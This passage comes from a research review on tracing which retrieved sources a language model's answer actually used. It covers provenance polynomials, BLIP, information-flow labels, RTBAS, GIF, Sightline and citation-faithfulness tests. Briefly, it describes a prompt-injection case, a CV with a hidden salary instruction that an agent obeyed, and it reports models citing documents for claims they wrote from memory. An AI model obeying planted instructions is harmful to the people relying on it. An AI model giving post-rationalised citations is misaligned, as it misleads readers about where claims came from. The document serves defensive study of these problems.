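| Documents 1 and 4 | 3.89 | 0 | 3.89 |
| Document 2 | 0 | −3.89 | −3.89 |

For single documents, the necessity column gives leave-one-out scores. Documents 1 and 4 score the same as Document 2, even though Document 2 doesn't mention the opening year. This is because removing Document 1 or Document 4 leaves the other to support the sentence, just as setting either variable in the polynomial d1 + d4 to zero leaves the other. The sufficiency test distinguishes Document 2 from the other two, because the sentence becomes unlikely when only Document 2 is left.

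Random removals work better because a quarter of them take out both copies. Fitting the linear formula to the four equally likely combinations of keeping or removing Documents 1 and 4 gives each document a weight of 3.89, before the LASSO penalty shrinks it slightly. If Document 1 were the only source of the year, its weight would be 7.78. Every extra copy halves the weights again, so with three copies each gets about 1.95. With five copies, only one random removal in 32 takes out all of them, and a set of 32 removals has a 36% chance of containing no such case. ContextCite would then detect no effect. Its developers warn that the linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

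Lawyers and philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If two people each fire a fatal shot at someone, the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot passes the test of whether the victim would have lived without it. *Sightline* gives a computer-checked proof of the equivalent result for prompts. If a prompt contains two or more interchangeable copies of the same content, so that the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains, then removing any single copy has no effect, and the output can change only if every copy is removed.

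Copies in real prompts are rarely interchangeable in this strict sense, because a model may respond slightly to a copy's position or to the number of copies. To measure this effect, the researchers built 400 groups of prompts in which a value appeared once, twice or three times alongside an unrelated distractor. They kept the groups where the output retained the value in all three versions. They evaluated each method by AUROC, the probability that it scores the value above the distractor, where 50% is chance.

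On four small open models, leave-one-out scored between 92.9 and 96.6 without extra copies, and between 54.0 and 68.8 with two. ContextCite did better on every model but still fell to between 64.9 and 90.4 with two extra copies. Both methods still beat guessing, which suggests that the copies were not perfectly interchangeable, though leave-one-out barely did so on the weakest model.

The retriever selects passages that resemble the same question, so they are likely to repeat each other. Designers can delete exact duplicates, as Faizan and Alharthi did when they removed 464,067 of the 973,367 passages in their collection. Articles that state the same fact in different words are harder to detect, and designers would want to keep an independent second source anyway because it makes the claim more credible.

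Parametric memory acts like one more copy. If the model's weights, W, already encode the fact that the bridge opened in 1962, the polynomial is in effect d1 + W, and removing Document 1 changes little. A low leave-one-out score can therefore mean that the model did not use the passage, that another passage repeats it, or that the weights already encode the fact. Removing all the passages at once helps to separate these cases. If the sentence stays likely, the model can produce it without any of them. If it becomes unlikely, at least one passage mattered, and the search has to continue with groups of passages, of which there are more than a billion for thirty passages.

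### Evidence that reproduces the answer

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem of duplicates by looking for text sufficient to produce the answer. Their work began with journalists who wanted to search more than 3,500 police cases, spanning over 1.5 million pages, for the names of officers who had used force. The journalists often had to read dozens of pages to check a single answer. A short piece of evidence would help them only if it had led to that answer.

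Lin and colleagues call a subset of the text verifiable provenance if the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question when it sees only that subset. The subset is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer. For the opening year, the relevant sentence from Document 1 is minimal verifiable provenance by itself, and so is the one from Document 4. Each sentence corresponds to one term of the polynomial d1 + d4.

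The evidence a model cites for its own answer often fails this test. On five sets of 500 questions, the researchers asked three models, all now old, to list the sentences behind an answer. They call roughly half of this evidence unverifiable, but by their own averages the share that failed to reproduce the answer was 26% for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. Similarity search was no more dependable. Even when it returned a tenth of the text, those passages reproduced the answer in only 49–78% of cases, depending on the dataset.

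A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ subsets, so trying them all is hopeless. A simpler search deletes one sentence at a time and keeps the deletion if the answer survives. On scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, shortens the search in two phases:

1. **Prune.** Cut the text into 20 blocks and rank them by similarity to the question and answer. Add blocks from the top of the ranking until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, switch to a binary search for how many the model needs.
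2. **Refine.** Delete sentences from the end of what remains, first one, then two, then four, doubling for as long as the answer survives. After a failure, go back to one. Repeat the whole pass until no deletion succeeds.

Working from the end saves money because successive prompts begin with the same text, and model providers charge less for text they have just processed. A poor ranking only makes the search longer and more expensive, and the final subset still passes the test.

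With GPT-4o mini, BLIP's recommended version reduced the scientific papers to 3.3% of their length, Wikipedia articles to 4.6% and the shorter HotpotQA texts to 7.9%. Finding the evidence cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as answering the question and took four to eight seconds on average. On two sets of 100 questions about tables with known correct rows, BLIP's evidence always included those rows, and in 96–100% of cases it included no others. GPT-4o identified exactly the right rows in 62–79% of cases.

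Eight people also tried the system on police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial filings. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages retrieved by similarity. They said BLIP's evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the retrieved passages. The study was small, but it addressed the journalists' need to check an answer without reading the whole file.

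BLIP's search accepts only subsets that reproduce the answer, but when two answers differ in wording, it relies on a language model to judge whether they are equivalent. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 pairs of sentences. Also, repeated runs gave identical text only 93–99% of the time even when the models always picked the most likely word, though most of the differences were harmless.

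A search for a "minimal" subset can also miss a smaller one that produces the answer. Suppose sentence 1 alone produces the answer, adding sentence 2 spoils it, and adding sentence 3 restores it. A search that starts with all three will stop there and treat them as minimal if deleting any one sentence loses the answer. This can happen only if adding text sometimes destroys a correct derivation. In tests on three datasets, more than 95% of questions had an unbroken chain of subsets, all producing the answer, that led down to the small one. For those questions, no smaller part of a minimal subset reproduces the answer.

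A subset of passages can reproduce the answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper was published. Two passages state the year, but a reference-list entry for a different paper contains the same year and also leads the model to the right answer. BLIP can look for several subsets and show them to the user, who stops when one is convincing. Looking for up to five subsets raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question, and the search is not guaranteed to find every subset.

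Claims about averages and absences cause a more serious problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone reproduces the answer and counts as minimal evidence for it. Similarly, a model that reads only Document 2 will find no closure other than the one in March 2021. BLIP could therefore delete Documents 1 and 3 and return Document 2 as the evidence that no other closure has been recorded. The claim depended on reading all the documents, but the minimal subset leaves out the ones that mention no closure.

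The test also gives little evidence of which source the model used the first time. If the sentences from Documents 1 and 4 both survive the pruning phase, BLIP tries deleting the later one first in the refinement phase. That deletion succeeds, so BLIP keeps Document 1. If the documents were in the opposite order, BLIP would keep Document 4, even if the model had relied equally on both.

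## Can labels be narrowed to the sources a model used?

If a small set of passages can reproduce an answer, a system can discard that answer and have the model write a new one from those passages alone. The model may have used other passages the first time, but that matters much less because the reader never sees the first answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to shorten the labels in taint tracking, which otherwise attaches {1, 2, 3} to every sentence about the bridge.

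### Writing the answer again from fewer documents

Siddiqui and colleagues call a label more permissive if it lies lower in the lattice. With source labels, that means it names fewer documents. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer y from all the retrieved documents, whose joined label is L.
2. A search tries labels below L. For each candidate L′, it keeps only the documents whose labels lie at or below L′ and measures how well the model predicts y from them.
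3. If the prediction is nearly as good as before, the search continues to the labels below L′. If not, it abandons that branch.
4. The application picks one of the lowest labels that passed. The model writes a new answer y′ from those documents alone, and the system returns y′ with the new label.

The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of y. A perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1, and worse predictions have higher values. A label passes if

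perplexity(y | documents under L′) − perplexity(y | all documents) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the designer chooses.

Suppose the user asks only when the bridge opened, and the tolerance λ is 0.2. With all three documents, the words of "The bridge opened in 1962" have a mean probability of 0.80, so the perplexity is 1.25. With only Document 1, the mean is 0.78 and the perplexity is 1.28, well within the tolerance. With only Documents 2 and 3, the mean falls to 0.50 and the perplexity rises to 2.00, so the label {2, 3} fails. The search therefore returns {1}, and the model answers again after reading only Document 1.

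If a fourth document repeats the opening year, the search can return both {1} and {4}, which correspond to the two terms of the provenance polynomial d1 + d4. Similarly, in one of the researchers' tests, a question about two people's records can be answered either from documents A, B and C together or from A and D, so the correct result is the pair of labels {A, B, C} and {A, D}.

The new label is safe because the model does not receive the other documents when it generates y′, so it cannot copy, paraphrase or follow instructions from them. If the search makes a mistake, the new answer may be worse than the old one, but its label will still list every document the model was given to generate it. This holds even when a document contains hostile instructions, because ordinary code controls what goes into the second prompt.

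This argument has a gap because the search reads every document. Suppose Document 3 also stated, wrongly, that the bridge opened in 1963, and the model's first answer repeated the error. The search would then select {3}, and the reader would see 1963. Document 3 therefore helps determine whether the reader sees the answer labelled {1}, even though that label omits it. This is an implicit flow, which strict non-interference would forbid. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a variant that avoids the gap. If the application knows in advance which label it needs, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label.

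The tests of the search used Llama 2 models, which are now very old. In the test with the most possible labels, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The search found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 86% of 64 questions. Asking the model which documents had influenced the answer gave the right set for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

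The researchers summarise their results as exact labels in at least 75% of cases, but their figures for news articles are 73–75% with a perfect retriever that supplied every relevant article and about 64% with a realistic one. In both these tests, the search started from the dataset's correct answer rather than one the model had written. In 40 short agent conversations where the model wrote its own answers, the search improved the label in 17 or 19 of the 20 cases where improvement was possible, depending on the model.

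The search also sometimes drops documents that the answer needs. In the news test with the smaller model and a perfect retriever, about 23% of the improved labels left out an article that the correct answer needed. This does not harm security, because the model then answers without that article, but it is worse for provenance. If the search drops Document 3, the model may guess the cost of the repairs or recall it from training, and the sentence's label would name only the remaining documents.

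Another obstacle is the number of model calls the search needs. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, it needs a few extra calls. Citations are the worst case because they require a separate label for every document, and the number of possible combinations of labels doubles with each document.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by hiding text before the agent writes. A screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step, and the system joins their labels. It then blanks out every part whose label is not at or below the joined label, and the agent continues from what is left. One version of the screener uses a second language model to pick the relevant parts. Another measures attention with a small open model and passes the measurements to a trained classifier, which was right 81% of the time on test data.

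In RTBAS, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a screening error can hide information the agent needs, but it cannot remove the label from text the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and lost about 2% of task utility. The argument for RTBAS has the same gap as the argument for Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because the screener reads the whole conversation before deciding what to hide.

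### Measuring the flow into each word

Both methods treat a document as either used or unused. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, instead measures how much information flows from a stretch of the prompt into the next token. Before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF is based on what would happen if small random noise were added to the embeddings of, say, Document 1. If a reader who saw only the next token could learn something about the noise, information has flowed from Document 1 to that token.

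The standard measure of what one random quantity reveals about another is mutual information. Let U be the noise, Y the next token, p_U the model's probabilities for that token under a particular noise value, and H the entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Then

I(U; Y) = H(average of p_U) − average of H(p_U).

In a simplified case, the noise has two equally likely values. The model gives "1962" a probability of 0.9 under one value and 0.5 under the other, and gives the rest to "1963". The average probabilities are then 0.7 and 0.3, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropies under the two noise values are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, which average 0.73 bits. The flow is the difference, about 0.15 bits. If the noise did not affect the probabilities, the flow would be zero.

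A real embedding has thousands of numbers, so nobody can compute this average exactly for a large model. GIF uses an approximation based on derivatives:

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here τ is the variance of the noise, and the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's last internal state changes when the embeddings change, W converts that state into a score for each token, and F converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities. The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. Štorek and colleagues proved the bound and had the proof checked in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step.

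This bound is local, so it covers only tiny changes around the actual prompt. Changing 1962 to 1963 in Document 1 is not a tiny change, because it replaces one embedding with another. The distinction matters most when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, every entry of F has size p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely token. This size is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A year copied from Document 1 with near certainty can therefore show almost no flow, even though a different year in the document would have changed the answer.

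GIF nevertheless did well at finding attacks and leaks. In one example, an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeyed. GIF attributed 82 bits of the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. In a larger evaluation, Štorek and colleagues ran six open models on three agent benchmarks, two about planted instructions and one about private data. GIF ranked the tokens in the context by their influence on each action, and the researchers counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the planted or private text. They then measured how often this count was higher in a run with a violation than in one without.

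On average, GIF's score was higher 91%, 92% and 75% of the time on the three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. RTBAS's attention method, as reimplemented for the comparison, scored 84%, 76% and 57%. On a sample from the same benchmarks, GIF scored 91% and a GPT-5.5 judge scored 87%, and GIF cost about a ninth as much. Measuring with the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, instead of the model that had produced the run, changed the final detection score by at most 0.7 points.

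GIF comes closer than the other methods to what a citation needs because it gives a separate result for each output token. One could compare how strongly the three documents flow into "1962" and into "corrosion". But planted commands and private details stand out more than ordinary facts, and Štorek and colleagues note that the benchmarks have no ground truth for what influenced each action. Their results do not show how accurately GIF would trace a sentence in a summary.

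### What counts as reaching the output

To test whether a label is too long, researchers need examples that come with a judgement about which inputs reached the output. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built such examples from 4,154 Python files in open-source programs that call language models. They identified each piece of data that a program inserts into a prompt, such as a question or a document. GPT-5.2 Thinking proposed plausible values for the data, GPT-5.2 answered the prompts, and GPT-5.2 Thinking classified how each input related to the answer. This produced 9,083 input-output pairs.

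The researchers defined 24 labels, based on five levels of preservation and on whether the output is prose, structured data or code. The bridge documents could produce every level:

| Level | What survives in the output | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The words | "opened in 1962" |
| Semantic | The meaning | "the crossing shut in the third month of 2021" |
| Compressed | The main points | Two sentences about a long inspection report |
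| Signal | A decision, score or category | "Yes", when asked whether repairs ran over budget |
| Blocked | Nothing visible | A document that the model ignored |

The model ignored 13.2% of the inputs, and 15.4% were blocked for any reason, including refusals and missing information. For whole calls, the conservative rule of labelling an output with every input was therefore correct about 85% of the time. This leaves less room for improvement than the complaints about label creep suggest, although a single unnecessary label can block an agent's action.

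Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the pairs by hand. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.79, and their agreed labels matched the model's at 0.82. People can therefore apply the scheme fairly consistently, but they judge only whether the input is visible in the output. In a separate test, the scheme marked 41 inputs as having no route to a dangerous operation, such as running generated code, but human reviewers found that two did reach one. Xu and colleagues attribute these errors to indirect influence, for example when instructions subtly shape the style of the generated code.

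One label, "Mostly Common Knowledge", comes close to identifying claims from parametric memory. It applies when the output relies on general knowledge and the input has only a weak influence, as with the word "corrosion". GPT-5.2 Thinking gave this label to just 14 pairs. It labeled 38.2% of inputs "Content Expansion", meaning that the model generated new material in a direction set by the input. Some of that material presumably came from the weights, but the scheme records only how the input contributed.

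### Attention as the only route

*Sightline*, a paper and tool from November 2026, uses this scheme's definition of reaching the output and tries to predict from inside the model whether a source meets it. It starts from the structure of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer represents text as a row of positions, one for each token, and passes them through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads let a position take in information from earlier positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every other operation in the layer works on one position at a time.

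Information in Document 1 can therefore reach the answer only through attention, either directly or by way of positions in between. Sightline's developers proved a bound based on this fact. The effect of a small change at position s on what a head passes to a later position t is at most

a(t, s) × c,

where a(t, s) is the attention weight that t gives to s, and c depends on the model's other numbers at those positions. Applying the bound layer by layer shows that if no attention route connects a document to the output, a small change to the document has no first-order effect. In other words, the derivative of the output with respect to the document is zero.

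In practice this clears hardly any inputs, because attention gives almost every earlier position at least a little weight. A designer would like to treat very faint attention as zero, but the paper includes a counterexample. Imagine a head that divides its attention between a document and a neutral position, and let the document's content be a single number u. The head gives the document a weight of

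1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

The document determines which word the model writes, even when the attention weight is tiny. If u is −1, the weight is about 0.000000002. If u were 1, the weight would be almost 1 and the model would write a different word. This is the attention version of the branch that Fenton's program skipped. The paper gives a similar counterexample for derivatives, in which an input determines the output but has a tiny gradient. A large attention weight doesn't prove that the model used a document either, since a head can attend strongly to the document and pass on none of its content.

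These counterexamples are artificial, and real models seem to behave better. In Qwen3-8B, each of 11,746 inputs that reached the output received an attention weight of at least 0.01 from 11 or more heads. This result covers only one model and one collection of prompts, so a system that removes labels based on attention still needs an estimate of how often it will be wrong.

Sightline gets that estimate from labelled examples. It runs the recorded prompt and answer through the model once and stores three measurements for each attention head: the average attention from the output to the input, the highest attention at any one position, and the input's share of all the attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so each input gets 3 × 36 × 32 = 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression, which the researchers call the readout, combines them into one score. Some of its weights are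 negative, so more attention from certain heads can lower the score.

### Setting the threshold

The tool removes an input's label if the score falls below a threshold, and it chooses the threshold by a method called conformal prediction. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration groups and the designer is willing to miss 1% of true flows, meaning inputs that really did reach the output. In the experiments, a group is a software repository together with its copies. The procedure is:

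1. Draw one true flow at random from each group and compute its score.
2. Sort the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊0.01 × (1,000 + 1)⌋ = ⌊10.01⌋ = 10.
4. Use the 10th smallest score as the threshold, and remove labels only from inputs that score below it.

If a new group resembles the old ones, the score of a true flow from it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The tool misses the flow only if the flow's score is below the threshold, which can happen only if it ranks among the lowest ten. The probability of that is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%. With fewer than 99 groups, k would be 0 and the tool would remove nothing.

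The argument works for any score, but a poor score requires a threshold so low that the tool can remove very little. This is why measures based on small changes do badly. If more than 1% of true flows come from confident outputs and score almost zero, the threshold is also near zero, and few unused inputs score below it.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases resemble the calibration data. A retrieval system that answers questions about bridges would need its own calibration data, since its prompts may look quite different from those in miscellaneous software repositories. The 1% is an average over call sites, the places where programs call the model, so the error rate can be higher for some kinds of output. In one analysis with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows in the fifth of outputs where Qwen3-8B was most confident. Calibrating each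 fifth separately corrects this and reduces pruning only slightly.

### How much Sightline removes

The researchers tested Sightline on 4,918 inputs for each of four small open models, using 2,103 groups of repositories that were new to the readout. With the 1% target, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows. It removed 65.6%, 58.5% and 61.6% of the unnecessary labels for three ordinary transformers, and 43.9% for Nemotron, a hybrid model with only four attention layers. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. When the researchers calibrated Sightline on a different collection of programs, it still removed 43.8% to 60.1%.

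It also worked in two situations where other methods fail. In the duplication test, it still ranked the original value above the distractor at least 99% of the time with two extra copies in the prompt. On the most confident outputs, it ranked true flows above unused inputs 91–96% of the time, compared with 63–75% for the stronger version of GIF.

Even at a 1% miss rate, roughly one in ten of Sightline's label removals would be wrong, because most inputs in these programs reach the output. If 13 of 100 inputs were unused, about the proportion in the test, Sightline would remove roughly eight of the 13 unnecessary labels and about one of the 87 correct ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers calculated the miss rate by call site. This error rate may be acceptable for an agent's security policy. In a test on AgentDojo with a 5% target, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary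 labels and let none of 34 attack calls through. But in a citation system, each wrong removal would lead the reader to think that a document the model used had played no part.

Sightline also works with closed models, whose attention nobody outside the company can see. An open model reads the recorded prompt and answer, and Sightline uses that model's attention instead. The researchers tested this by treating each of their four models as closed in turn, and found it about as accurate as having the model read its own output. This suggests that Sightline mainly detects a relation between two texts. The open model did not write the answer, so its attention cannot show what happened inside the model that did.

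### From inputs to claims

Even a perfect version of Sightline would leave the bridge answer with the label {1, 2, 3}, because the answer takes the opening year from Document 1, the closing date from Document 2, and the overrun from Document 3. Sightline tests whether an input affected any part of the output, so it can remove a fourth document that the model did not use, but it cannot identify the sources of each sentence.

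A claim-level version would have to measure attention only at the positions where the model wrote a particular claim. This looks easy to do, because Sightline already records attention at every output position before averaging, and GIF's results for single tokens could be combined in the same way. A harder problem, which also affects ContextCite, is that a claim such as the 28% may follow from earlier sentences in the answer, and much of the attention would then go to those sentences. The tracker would have to give each of them its own label and pass that label on, which would bring back some of the label creep that the method was meant to remove. These indirect routes are too important to ignore, since direct attention from the output to the input on Qwen3-8B accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing the input.

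The examples used for training and calibration would also have to change. For Sightline's examples, three language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) read each prompt and output and decided whether the output visibly reflected the input. They agreed well, at 0.76 before they saw one another's reasons. But, as with NeuroTaint, a judge that finds 1962 in both Document 1 and the answer will report a flow even if the model wrote the year from memory. A readout trained on such judgements learns to recognise matching content, which is closer to detecting support than origin.

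Better examples would come from experiments in which researchers change a fact in a document, run the model again and see whether the claim changes too. Sightline describes a simpler test, which planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in prompts so that the model could not have known them from training. In 476 outputs the model repeated the planted value exactly, and Sightline reported the flow every time. But exact copying is the easiest flow to detect, and because the test included only true flows, it could not show whether Sightline also reports flows that did not occur.

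The calibration would then need groups of questions and documents like those the system will handle, and the miss rate would need to be counted by claim. As with checkers, small error rates would add up in long answers. If an answer had forty claims with one source each, a 1% miss rate would give about a 67% chance of keeping every source, assuming misses were independent. The chance could be higher in practice, because misses in the same answer tend to occur together.

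None of these methods lists the model's weights as a source on a label. Attention carries information between positions in the prompt and the answer, while the model's weights are used at every position, so no attention weight measures how much a word depends on training. If the model wrote "because of corrosion" from memory, a claim-level tracker could at best give all three documents a low score. That would be a useful warning, but Document 2 could still score high, because the model may have attended closely to its mention of the closure while taking the cause from its weights.

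## Does a supporting citation show that the claim came from the source?

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1962" from memory and cites Document 1, which gives the same year. A model that read the year in Document 1 could produce exactly the same sentence and citation. Neither a careful reader nor a perfect checker could tell which model used the document, because they would be comparing the same sentence with the same passage in both cases.

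In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system supplied the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example of post-rationalisation, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory. If it then cites a document that calls Berlin the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the name matches, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

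Researchers can't detect a correct but unfaithful citation from the answer alone, so they change the passages and run the model again. Three studies that did this reported rates from about 1% to 57%.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant words to a passage should not change which passage a model cites, provided the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations, on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test had three steps:

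1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 55% when the first answer had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the retriever had supplied it but the first answer had not cited it. These rates cover only the 63–70% of answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

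Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. They measured how often the model would have cited the passage anyway, without the planted words, and subtracted that rate:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

For a passage that the first answer did not cite, the control rate is always zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt and a model that always picks the most likely word will then repeat its original answer. With the words planted, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on Natural Questions. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based question sets, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text and produces longer answers.

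The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79–90%, but the rate without planted words was 100%, because the researchers had picked those passages for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

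Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The result is unsurprising, because an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation still earns the full reward for the answer. However, the researchers gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, and the agents might cite differently in normal use.

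Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model may have a legitimate reason to move its citation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. A more basic limitation is that the test shows how the model chose its citation but not where it got the claim. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then chosen its citation by matching words. A model that answered from memory and cited the article both times would still pass.

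Some evidence from inside a model suggests that choosing a citation and producing an answer are separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and asked it for the capital of Uganda. They then asked the same question with an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made it start a citation. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, although we would expect it to be if the citation depended on how the model had found the answer.

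Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document depends heavily on matching names between the question and the document. When they amplified the components involved by a fifth, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the accuracy of the answers barely changed. But they studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they could not establish that citing and answering are fully separate processes.

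### Changing the fact itself

Abbas and colleagues tested the claim instead of the citation, using a method they call counterfactual value substitution:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the question contains it too.
2. Replace the value with a false one in every passage and every title.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, label the claim as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

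For the bridge, this would mean changing 1962 to 1990 in Document 1. A model that still answered "1962" could not have read that year in the prompt.

The researchers ran 800 questions on each of six open models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 13.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, almost twice the 8.2% of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size was not the only factor. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for the other claims.

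An error in the first version of the test had roughly doubled the rates. The researchers had edited the text of each passage but not its title. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test would have attributed the answer to memory. The error was found when people judged some of the answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements came from the unedited titles.

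Correcting this reduced the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Before the correction, all the rates had been between 12% and 22%, and the researchers had taken this consistency for a real finding.

The rates also depend on how believable the false value is. For the two largest Qwen models, they were 4.6% and 8.5% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% and 13.3% with the standard change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% and 17.6% with a change of 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a date two centuries too early is showing good judgement. The researchers therefore call what they measured "resistance to contradicting evidence", and the results for the smallest change probably come closest to showing where the claim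 came from.

The largest Qwen model sometimes gave the edited answer with a caveat. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers counted its 140 answers of this type as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise this model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

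The test covers only part of what a model writes, because it needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. It could not be applied to "because of corrosion", which has no value to replace. About 70% of answers in the main set of questions had such a number, but only about a fifth did in the two sets with longer explanations or lists. Those two sets together produced only seven claims from memory. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the rise with size can't be used to estimate a figure for today's much larger commercial models.

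### Why the rates differ

| Study | Change to the passages | What counts as a failure | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Copy words from the answer into another passage | The model cites that passage | Command R+ | 12–57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | The same, for passages not yet cited | The citation for that claim moves | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.9–14.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Replace a value everywhere | The answer keeps the original value | Six models up to 14 billion parameters | 1.2–15.7% |

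Some of the gap between 57% and 14.0% on Natural Questions arises because Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the phrase did not reappear. If they had included those answers, and none had cited the altered passage, 57% would have become 36–40%. The missing control does not explain the gap, because both figures are for passages that the first answer had not cited, and the control rate for those is zero as long as the model gives the same answer to the same prompt.

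The citation format may account for much of the rest. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original. In Wallat and colleagues' examples, an answer can cite several documents for one phrase, so the altered passage can be cited alongside the others. The models and the length of the planted phrases also differed, and neither study separates these effects.

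Abbas and colleagues' rates look similar to Khan and Bhuyan's, but this does not mean the studies confirm each other. One counts citations that follow planted words, while the other counts values that stay the same when the passages change. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### What the model knew and what it used

Editing passages and generating a second answer is too slow for everyday use, and it only works when there is a value to edit. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether existing methods could identify claims that came from the model's memory. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5.

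Entailment checkers, which judge whether a passage implies a claim, did no better than guessing at whether a claim came from its cited source. The main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and the average for four checkers was 0.53. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes.

That argument is sound for ordinary answers, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. The researchers had removed the original value from the passages given to the checkers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the others. Searching for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checkers missed a plain contradiction. In ordinary use, Document 1 does give 1962, so there is no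 contradiction to find, and even a perfect checker could not tell that the claim came from memory.

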